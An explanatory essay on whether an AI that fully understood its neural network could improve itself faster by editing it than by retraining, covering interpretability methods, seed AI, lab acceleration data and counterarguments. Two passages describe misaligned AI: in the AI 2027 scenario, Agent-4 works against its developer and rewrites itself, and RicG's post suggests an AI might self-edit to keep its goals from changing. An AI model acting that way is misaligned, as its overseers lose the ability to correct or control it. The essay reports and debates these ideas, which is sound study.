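# Would fully understanding neural networks let AI improve itself faster?

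## Neural networks, interpretability and the ways AI systems are improved

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a more capable one, which then helps build the next. AI laboratories already use their current models to help build new ones. They still produce the new models by training, an automatic procedure that adjusts a neural network until it performs well. Training works whether or not anyone understands the resulting network. Some writers argue that an AI that fully understood its own network could improve itself faster by editing that network.

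### Weights, activations and training

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. The largest language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, have hundreds of billions of them or more. After training, the weights stay fixed from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes while processing an input, so they change with the input. The architecture is the fixed plan of the network's layers and how they connect, which engineers choose before training.

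In pretraining, the first stage, developers start from random weights and run the network on enormous quantities of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that really came next: a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 1 in 1,000 gives a loss of about 6.9. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

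new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

Each training step changes the weights very little, but training consists of a huge number of steps. Later stages adjust the same weights for other purposes. Developers may train the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely.

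Developers can train a neural network without knowing what any particular weight does. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note that developers only need to design the training process and almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Gradient descent is in this respect a form of search, because it uses a score to find better weights. A researcher who tries twenty settings and keeps the best one is also searching, but more slowly.

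### The parts of a transformer

According to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own AI-assisted research, all current frontier models use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically dozens.

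Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes how relevant every earlier token is, then brings in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time, passing its vector through many simple units called neurons.

Neither component replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something and adds the result, so that the vector at any position is a running total:

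current vector = original token vector + outputs of earlier attention heads + outputs of earlier feed-forward layers

This running total is the residual stream. Later components take their input from it, so one head can use what another has computed. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. Because the design is additive, researchers can remove one term from the sum and see what difference it makes.

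### Features, circuits and how researchers test them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's weights and activations to find out what algorithms the network has learned. Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual procedure as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it.

Even the first step in understanding a network, choosing which parts to study, is difficult. Researchers found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and attention heads have the same problem. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a grammatical role, and it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations rather than to one neuron.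 In a space of 4,000 dimensions, only 4,000 directions can be at exact right angles to each other, but vastly more can be nearly at right angles. Since most features are absent from most inputs, a network can use these extra directions with only a little interference between features, which would explain why many neurons have no single clear meaning.

Sparse autoencoders are a tool for undoing this packing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions and re-expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

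activation ≈ (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

with nearly all the strengths at zero. Its training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of too many directions at once. Researchers then look at which texts switch a given direction on, and may find that it responds to, say, legal language. Sharkey and colleagues count the lack of solid theoretical foundations for such methods among the field's open problems.

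A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) defines it as a set of features and the weights that connect them.

Researchers have to intervene on a circuit to confirm what it does, because a component may be active during a task without contributing to it. In ablation, they remove a component, often by setting its output to zero, and measure what the model can no longer do. In patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If copying in an activation from a run on the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris", that activation held the information that determined the answer.

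### A worked example: the induction head

The best-known circuit in language models handles repetition. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, the circuit makes B more likely to come next when A reappears. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a text that contains "The cat sat on the mat" early on. When "The cat" appears again, the circuit makes "sat on the mat" more likely to follow.

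*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains that an induction circuit takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds information to each position about the token just before it. If the text contains "cat sat", the vector at "sat" now also records that "cat" preceded it. When the model reaches a second "cat", the later head, which is the induction head proper, finds the position with "cat" recorded as the preceding token and raises the score of "sat" as the next token. In effect, the circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

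The rule does not depend on which tokens A and B are, so it works on names or invented words that never occurred in training. This makes it a simple case of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. Chris Olah, then at Anthropic, first found the mechanism in a two-layer model, according to a teaching chapter from Bau Lab.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this account with an ablation experiment on models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which had to learn artificial token sequences from context. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the two smaller models to chance performance. The largest model got much worse but stayed above chance, so some of its ability must come from outside the induction heads. Removing the same number of other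 heads, picked at random, had little or no effect.

Theory also explains part of how induction heads form. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found a fairly simple structure in the weights that implement them. Using a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional region of the space of possible weights, and observed that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. This explanation is unusually complete, but it covers a very small system. In large models, even the definition of an induction head is loose. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that they first used the term for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together.

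### Three levels of understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals such as better control or design. Such understanding comes in degrees, and it helps to separate three levels.

At the lowest level a researcher can locate a computation. The ablation experiment does this for induction heads, since it picks out the heads on which the ability depends. At the next level the researcher can predict the effect of a change before making it: what would happen, for instance, if one doubled the strength of the copying step, including any side effects on text that has nothing to do with repetition. At the highest level the researcher can rewrite the computation as readable code. For an idealised induction head the code is short:

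```
for each earlier position j:
    if token[j-1] == current_token:
        raise the score of token[j]
```

Real attention heads are messier than this, and a faithful rewrite would have to match them on every input. The code also won't always resemble what a programmer would have written. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). It had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards.

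Mature interpretability is the hypothetical state in which the second level holds for a whole network, so that its mechanisms are understood well enough to predict the effects of changing them. The third level would also let an engineer or an AI work on the network much as programmers work on ordinary software. Sharkey and colleagues judged in 2025 that the field still needed considerable progress to meet most of its goals.

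### Two kinds of self-improvement

Companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Some count any contribution by an AI to improving models, as ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. How the improvement gets into the model matters more here than how autonomous the process is.

In automated AI research, AIs do the work of human researchers. They write code, run experiments and compare results to develop a better training recipe, which is then used to train a better model. They can do this without knowing anything about their own internals. In direct self-modification, an AI uses its understanding of its own mechanisms to change them, which produces an altered version of the same system.

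A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, draws a similar line between an "easy" version, in which GPT-5 would train GPT-6, and a "hard" one, in which GPT-5 would turn itself into something else without losing the information in its weights. The post limits the hard version to changes that go beyond new values for the weights, such as swapping one type of component for another, whereas direct self-modification also includes well-understood edits to existing weights. One reply objects that the two versions lie on a continuum, since Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already writes most of the code used to improve it. This is a fair point about how far humans have left the process, but training a model is still different from editing one, even if an AI researcher could do some of both.

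### What laboratories do now

Laboratories now use AI to automate some AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of work inside the company, describes how researchers improve its models. They design a change, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test the change at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and integrate successful ideas into a core training run. Coding agents, models that carry out many-step computer work on their own, help with much of this. OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

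OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, gives more recent figures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help an estimated 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so better delegation could explain some of the rise.

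The origin of the ideas is harder to measure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed credited humans with the sampled ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra model. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgment.

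Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report on KSL. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous. The Rundown AI points out that the measure relies partly on ratings that Claude produced.

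METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, which counts of delegated tasks do not show. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 if one includes models from other laboratories. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. More generally, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies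 choose to release.

For example, Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude speeds up the code by rewriting it, running it, timing it and trying again, and doesn't need to know what the small model has learned.

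## The case that full understanding would let an AI improve itself by editing

### Seed AI

The argument that an AI could improve itself by understanding itself is older than today's language models. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the term "seed AI" for an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. The essay came out in a book on general AI in 2007.

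Yudkowsky's case starts from a contrast between evolution and engineering. Evolution keeps small changes that help immediately, but it almost never finds two changes that help together and do harm separately. For example, DNA has 64 three-letter codons but uses them for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many codons are redundant. Assigning a new amino acid to a redundant codon would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would also break every gene that already uses that codon, unless millions of other changes happened across the genome at the same time. Human engineers routinely plan such coordinated changes, and Yudkowsky expected that an AI with access to its own code could do the same.

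Humans can't improve themselves by editing their own brains, because they can introspect on their thoughts but not on their individual neurons. Human knowledge has grown enormously while the brain has stayed roughly the same. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement, because the intelligence doing the improving doesn't change. In strong self-improvement, each gain also makes the improver more capable.

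*Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with memory. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory runs on X, it can install the new algorithm in itself and approach the next task with a better memory. Yudkowsky calls this rewriting "your own source code in RAM" and distinguishes it from inventions such as farming or science, which leave the brain as it was.

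He used compound interest to show why the feedback matters. If someone spends the interest on a bond every year, the total received grows in a straight line:

y = m × t

If they reinvest the interest, the growth rate depends on what they have already accumulated, and the total grows exponentially:

dy/dt = m × y, so that y = e^(m × t) for a starting value of 1

Yudkowsky did not think equations like these could describe a real self-improving AI, but he drew the looser conclusion that a process fed back into itself tends either to die out or to explode, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about 1/400 of its size after 10,000 rounds, while at 1.0006 it grows to about 400 times its size.

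Yudkowsky did not claim that a weak AI could start such a reaction. His 2002 essay describes stages in an AI's understanding of its own code. At the lowest stage, the AI works like an optimising compiler, which makes programs run faster without changing what they compute. Later it understands what a piece of code is for, and then it can connect a measure of usefulness to particular algorithms, which lets it invent and test new ones. At the highest stage, it can connect the idea of intelligence to its own thinking, and that thinking to its source code. Yudkowsky added that even an AI that can invent new algorithms for itself may not invent better ones. In 2008 he expected the explosive phase to begin only when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do.

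### What deep learning changed

Yudkowsky's argument assumed that an AI could learn how it works by reading its code. A language model's source code is a fairly short program that defines its architecture and carries out the multiplications. An AI could easily read that program and learn how the multiplications proceed, but it wouldn't learn what algorithm the billions of weights implement.

Soares and Bensinger (2022) explain how the change came about in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the Singularity Institute. In 2003, they write, deep learning did not work and nothing else worked very well, so it was reasonable to guess that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. Anyone who did understand it would be able to build a small, clean AI and leave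 the rest to the AI. Instead, researchers found brute-force methods that produced a lot of intelligence with little understanding. Soares and Bensinger concede that this surprised Yudkowsky. They now think people may stumble into very capable AI before it does much self-improvement.

They still think the argument is sound, and find it plausible that people could have the first general reasoners work on their own architecture "and get a big boost". They say recursive self-improvement was mainly a reason to expect AI to far surpass humans, and seed AI was only a leading guess about how that would happen. A commenter disputes this history, pointing out that the Singularity Institute intended to build a seed AI.

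Yudkowsky's own predictions suggest that deep learning weakened the original case. In December 2008 he considered a scenario in which programmers push an AI to average human ability even though it cannot handle self-modification and has not gained insight into its own workings. He thought this unlikely and said that it would count against him to some degree if it happened. Current models look much more like that AI than like a seed AI. To modify itself directly, such a model must first work out what its own weights do.

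### The *AI 2027* scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues give one of the most detailed accounts of that step in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about a fictional company called OpenBrain and its models, Agent-0 to Agent-5. They describe much of the scenario as guesswork, and compare forecasting the strategy of superhuman AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In November 2025 they added a note to the web version explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level general AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario is therefore not evidence that self-editing works, but readers can examine its argument separately from the story.

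In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite signs that it is working against the company. Agent-4 amounts to 300,000 superhuman researchers, each working at 60 times human speed. In November 2027 it comes to understand its own circuits and untangles them, much as a software engineer turns messy code into a few clear lines. The result is Agent-5, part neural network and part conventional program, with many of its weights rewritten as readable code. Agent-5 is smarter than Agent-4, and cheaper and faster to run.

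The authors give an economic reason for Agent-4 to choose this route. Automated researchers make thinking cheap and plentiful, but they don't make computer chips plentiful to the same degree. Research that needs much thought and few large experiments therefore benefits most, and the authors put interpretability in that category. They imagine Agent-4 proceeding in four steps:

1. It interprets tiny models. It runs huge numbers of small experiments and builds theories of effects such as superposition and grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples.
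2. It distils tiny models. It uses those theories to find understandable and more efficient algorithms for tasks such as recognising images or predicting text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Agent-4 goes further than the researchers who decoded modular addition, because it finds algorithms that are new to humans.
3. It scales up the techniques. It works out which methods still function on larger networks, and refines them until they scale efficiently.
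4. It distils itself, using the scaled-up techniques to identify the important circuitry in Agent-4.

The list leaves out the decisive step. Identifying important circuitry is the lowest of the three levels of understanding, locating a computation, whereas building Agent-5 requires the highest, rewriting it. *AI 2027* gives little detail on how Agent-4 gets from one to the other, but it does give two reasons to expect large gains if Agent-4 succeeds.

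Gradient descent is a local search, so its small steps can leave the network in a region where further progress is slow. Suppose that changing part A of a network raises the loss by 0.1, changing part B also raises it by 0.1, and changing both lowers it by 0.5. Gradient descent follows the slope, so it will tend to avoid both changes. Someone who understood the two parts could make both changes at once. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to evolution, which left humans with a poorly designed eye and a brain whose size depends on the birth canal. The argument is essentially Yudkowsky's point about codons, applied to gradient descent instead of evolution.

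The other reason is that language models often learn complicated rules of thumb for particular domains where a general algorithm exists. For example, they are much worse at arithmetic than calculators. A model can call a calculator, but this takes time, and an AI that understood its own network could build an essentially perfect calculator into it. The authors suspect that more complex mental operations also have undiscovered general forms. The step from arithmetic to these operations is bigger than it may seem, because people already knew an exact algorithm for addition before anyone looked inside a network, but nobody has one for judging whether an experiment is worth running.

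Even in the scenario, automated AI research starts the acceleration, and self-editing adds to it later. Working out a network's mechanisms from the bottom up is too hard for Agent-3, and Agent-4 can already speed up AI research by a factor of about 70 before it becomes Agent-5.

### Small edits and secrecy

Another version of the argument is that interpretability could turn self-improvement into simple, repetitive work, which AIs do better than making large conceptual breakthroughs. If a network were readable enough, researchers could tell an AI to go through millions of its own tiny circuits and adjust each one to improve performance, which no human team could do by hand.

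This version requires less of the AI, but the scenario gives it less support. Adjusting circuits one at a time is a local search, and gradient descent already adjusts every weight at once. The AI would have to make changes that gradient descent can't, such as replacing a whole circuit with an exact algorithm or changing several circuits together.

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a 2023 post by LessWrong user RicG, describes an AI that solves interpretability, writes down the algorithms its network has learned, and replaces the network with explicit code. It then improves that code directly, without expensive training. RicG writes that the AI would need only "its weights, pen and paper". It could also leave some parts as neural networks and edit the rest. RicG adds that an AI might hesitate to train a successor whose goals could differ from its own, and that editing itself would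 avoid this problem.

RicG, who disclaims expertise in neural networks, lists the assumptions behind this picture, including that people or AIs can convert networks into algorithms at all, that algorithms are easier to reason about than weights, and that much more intelligence is possible than deep learning alone can reach. RicG says the shakiest assumption may be that the extracted algorithms would run efficiently on available hardware. Graphics processors are extremely good at multiplying matrices, so a network that looks wasteful in theory may still be hard to beat.

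The post's main recommendation is that no laboratory should let an AI examine its own weights. Soares (2023) takes a milder position in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supports interpretability research and considers it some of the best work available for making AI safe, but he finds it entirely plausible that a better understanding of AI systems would also help people make them much more capable. He therefore asks researchers to share any insight that could significantly advance the most capable systems only with a network of people committed not to use it that way.

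Soares guessed in 2023 that the field was not yet close to such insights. He also expected that, if the field succeeded well enough to matter for safety, it would find serious capability improvements first. Commenters on his post disagreed about how likely this was. One had seen only two papers in which interpretability led to better language models, and thought that most progress apart from scale had come from tinkering with architectures and keeping what worked. The same commenter also reported an argument that this might change because each round of tinkering costs more as models grow, which could push researchers to look for ideas inside the networks. Another worried that secrecy would hold back interpretability tools, which, like other software, improve when thousands of people use and modify them.

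### The argument in five premises

These writers imagine different AIs and different kinds of edit, but their arguments have a common structure. The claim that an AI with full understanding would improve itself faster by editing than by retraining, and would go on doing so, rests on five premises:

1. Readability: people or AIs can make trained networks readable, well enough to predict what a change would do.
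2. Removable waste: trained networks contain inefficient or needlessly narrow mechanisms for which better replacements exist.
3. Guidance: understanding a network shows which changes would make it more capable overall.
4. Speed: finding, making and testing such a change takes less time than getting the same gain by retraining.
5. Compounding: each gain makes the next one easier to find, so that the process doesn't soon run out.

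The conclusion needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 33% chance.

Readability and removable waste need not occur together. If a network is full of waste that nobody can locate, better training might remove some of it, but an AI could not do so by understanding itself. If a network is perfectly readable but already close to the best its hardware can run, the AI would gain little beyond an accurate description of itself. Readability also comes in degrees. RicG's partly converted AI needs to understand only the parts it replaces, provided it can predict how the new parts will interact with the old.

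An AI must be able to read its own design to some extent to guide its changes, but it could still misjudge them. Yudkowsky warned of this in his 2002 essay. Humans seem to have specialised brain machinery for recognising faces, which someone tidying up the mind's design might discard as irrelevant to general intelligence. Yet studies of people with brain damage suggested that the same machinery helps people acquire fine visual expertise of all kinds. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on these questions, objected more broadly that minds are like cities, whose parts depend on one another so intricately that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole, so they improve best by gradual change. If Hanson is right, an AI could know what every circuit does and still have to rely on search, which many researchers think has outperformed methods built on human understanding throughout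 the history of AI.

Even an AI that knew exactly what to change might be slow to do it. RicG guesses that an AI already capable of the work might need a couple of years to understand its own network fully. If each important edit then needed months of study and testing, understanding would improve AI, but laboratories would still get better models sooner by training them. Retraining may also become much faster as AIs automate more of the research, and editing would then have to be faster still to beat it.

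Self-improvement can fail to compound even if the rest of the argument holds. Yampolskiy (2015) gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, for a combined gain of about 24%, and after a few more passes it would stop improving. If every pass brought 20%, ten passes would make it more than six times as efficient. Yudkowsky gave similar examples in 2008, including EURISKO, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat that could modify some of its own rules for finding better rules. It improved itself a little and then stalled. Yudkowsky attributed such failures to the programs being far less capable than the people who wrote them and having few improvements available to them. A more capable AI would not have the first problem, but it could still run out of improvements to make.

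Speed alone would not help with that. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if human researchers would reach the limits of a line of research in five to ten years, AIs working 100 times faster would reach the same limits in 18 to 36 days. An AI that quickly removed all the waste it could find would improve once and then need another source of improvement. It might train a new network, which would contain new waste to remove. Editing would then improve each generation of models without replacing the training that produces them.

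## The case that search beats understanding

Many AI researchers expect training to keep outperforming methods that depend on understanding. They often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge of a problem, and by a large margin.

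### The bitter lesson

Sutton's first example is chess. Most researchers in computer chess tried to program in a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once programmed their systems to look for edges and simple shapes, but later replaced these methods with neural networks.

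Sutton argues that each time, built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies researchers, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper, and a method that can use more of it overtakes the one that relies on built-in knowledge. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale this way without limit.

In all of these examples, people put their own ideas about a task into a system. None involves reading what a trained network has learned and then improving it, and an AI that replaced one of its own circuits would not have to rely on how humans think they think. Sutton also acknowledges that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", although in practice time spent on one is time not spent on the other.

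The lesson is also about the long run. Sutton says researchers mistakenly work as if the available computation were constant, in which case human knowledge would be one of the only ways to make progress. In practice, far more computation becomes available soon after a typical research project ends. But if AIs did years of research in a few weeks, the supply of chips would hardly change in that time, and assuming constant computation would be much more accurate.

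Another passage in the essay argues more directly against self-editing. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and wants researchers to build only the methods that can discover this complexity. If he is right, most of a network would not reduce to a few clear lines of code, however well someone understood it. Addition has a short, exact algorithm, but knowing which cities have which landmarks, or how people phrase a polite refusal, may just be a huge number of details.

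### Why gradients are hard to beat by hand

Gradient descent is powerful partly because slopes are so cheap to compute. In a forward pass, the network processes some text and makes its predictions, which takes about two operations per weight for each token: a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers. At each layer it computes how the loss depends on that layer's weights and also how it depends on that layer's inputs, which the layer before needs. It therefore costs about as much as two forward passes:

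forward pass ≈ 2 × N operations per token

backward pass ≈ 4 × N operations per token

where N is the number of weights. For a network with 100 billion weights, the backward pass gives 100 billion slopes. Someone who nudged each weight in turn to see what happened to the loss would need 100 billion extra forward passes to learn the same thing.

The slopes also determine the best small change to the whole network. For a small step,

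change in loss ≈ sum over all weights of (slope × change in that weight)

Among all steps of the same total length, the one that goes straight down the slope lowers this sum the most. No amount of understanding can produce a better step of that length, measured on the same data. (Practical training methods rescale the step, because plain length isn't always the best way to measure its size.)

A person or an AI that reasons about circuits changes far fewer weights at once than gradient descent does. Suppose the loss has about the same slope for every weight, and an editor changes a million of the 100 billion weights in the best possible way. For a step of the same total length, the loss falls about 0.3% as much as it would with gradient descent, which is the square root of the fraction of weights changed. The editor can do better by choosing a circuit with unusually steep slopes, but gradient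 descent already moves those weights the most.

This argument applies only to small changes, because slopes are accurate only close to the current weights. Slopes don't predict what would happen if someone replaced a whole circuit, so an editor who wants to beat gradient descent must find large changes.

### What has lasted at scale

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan commented on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about an alternative to the transformer that drew on the study of induction heads. He said that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but that as far as he knew none of these had contributed to the best models or persisted as models grew. He thought the bitter lesson applied to almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks.

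In the replies, commenters listed exceptions: attention, skip connections (which create the residual stream), better ways of encoding word order, and layer normalisation, which keeps activations at a manageable size. A transformer contains all four. Structural ideas rarely survive, but the few that do can end up in every leading model. Chan drew a similar conclusion about interpretability: because so few advances last, we learn little from each failure, and a single success could have a very large effect.

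Better training data has probably contributed more than most structural ideas. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public training recipe and one public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer data made training 12 times as compute-efficient, while the newer model designs and training settings made it 3.7 times as compute-efficient. The two gains were mostly independent.

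Developers can find better data without looking inside a network. They filter the text in different ways, train a model on each version and compare the results. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, observed that automated researchers could do much of this by simple testing. But the experiment probably understates the value of model design. Patel and Han argue that better designs mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, and that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room for more text of uneven quality.

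### The argument from parity

In a 2022 reply to Soares and Bensinger, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, questioned whether AIs would be unusually good at improving AI. He saw this as one more human activity, and expected an AI roughly as good as humans in general to overtake them at AI research at roughly the same time as at other tasks. He guessed that AIs would become superhuman at between 15% and 60% of other tasks before they did at AI research. He admitted that he had made up this range and gave it only a 50% chance of being right.

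Christiano expected AIs to improve AI much as people do, by programming and running experiments, though in a relatively "dumb" way, trying many things and taking small steps. He expected progress to speed up over years, without a sudden threshold. Soares replied that self-improvement is easier to start in a clean design than in a huge opaque network, but he still guessed that some self-modification would be involved. So far, the laboratories' use of coding agents looks much more like what Christiano described.

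His point can be taken further. An AI that could reverse-engineer a network with hundreds of billions of weights would be an extraordinary scientist, so it should also be very good at choosing training data, designing experiments and inventing better versions of gradient descent. Editing by this AI therefore has to compete with training run by the same AI, not with today's training by human researchers.

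Faster thinking helps both retraining and editing, but it helps more when thinking takes up a larger share of the work. In an invented example, retraining achieves a certain gain with 100 days of thinking and 50 days of computation, while editing achieves the same gain with 400 days of thinking and 5 days of computation. At human speed, retraining takes 150 days and editing takes 405. If an AI thinks 50 times faster and the computers stay the same, retraining takes 52 days and editing takes 13.

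For now, extra thinking seems to speed up the training route. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) infers from METR's study of Anthropic that additional AI labour has already made research about twice as fast without a shortage of computation for experiments. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. But a shortage could still come later, and some algorithms may show their advantages only in larger training runs, which faster thinking cannot replace.

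### Agents that search

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how an AI can improve AI by searching. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. One program it improved was a matrix multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models, and the faster routine cut their training time by about 1%. Gemini models wrote the proposals, so they helped speed up their own training without examining any weights.

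Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the same idea to the training recipe in 2026 with a project called autoresearch. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, runs it, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better.

Small changes of this kind can add up. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes. One record introduced Muon, a training method that developers of much larger models later adopted. Another came from switching to a newly released software library, which took little thought and saved a lot of time. Four records are credited jointly to a person and an AI agent, and all four were fairly modest improvements. But the list of records omits the ideas that failed, and not everything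 that works on a model with 124 million weights will work on one a thousand times larger.

In the essay *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) doubts that such loops will lead to explosive progress. He describes recursive self-improvement as needing a closed loop in which each model yields bigger improvements than the last and nothing is lost along the way. He expects AI to become central to its own development but thinks friction will weaken every part of this process, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

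One source of friction is that agents can automate too narrow a range of research. Autoresearch tries to lower a single number, whereas a leading model has to do well by many measures at once, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. Lambert writes that the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stages after pretraining, is in the last 1–3% of performance.

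Lambert's objection also applies to editing. He cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", which holds that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. If Allen is right, this would slow an AI that relied on understanding itself at least as much as one that relied on trial and error.

More recent evidence is mixed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's November assessment found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against Lambert's forecast, at least so far. But *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, explains the same speed-up differently. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's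 models sped up similarly in late 2025, and each company's progress was roughly a straight line before and after its change. Anthropic may have got the same one-time benefit later. If so, AI assistance would explain less of the acceleration than METR thinks, and Lambert could still be right that progress follows a straight line, though the line would be steeper.

### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

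In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence from the "much simpler and less interpretable process" of training a network to predict a very large body of data. To show how quickly that process is improving, he released the losses of OpenAI's models after pretraining, measured on some of the company's own code that was kept out of training.

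*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are averages over all the tokens in the test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so a model with a loss of 0.91 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 40%, and one with a loss of 0.76 about 47%.

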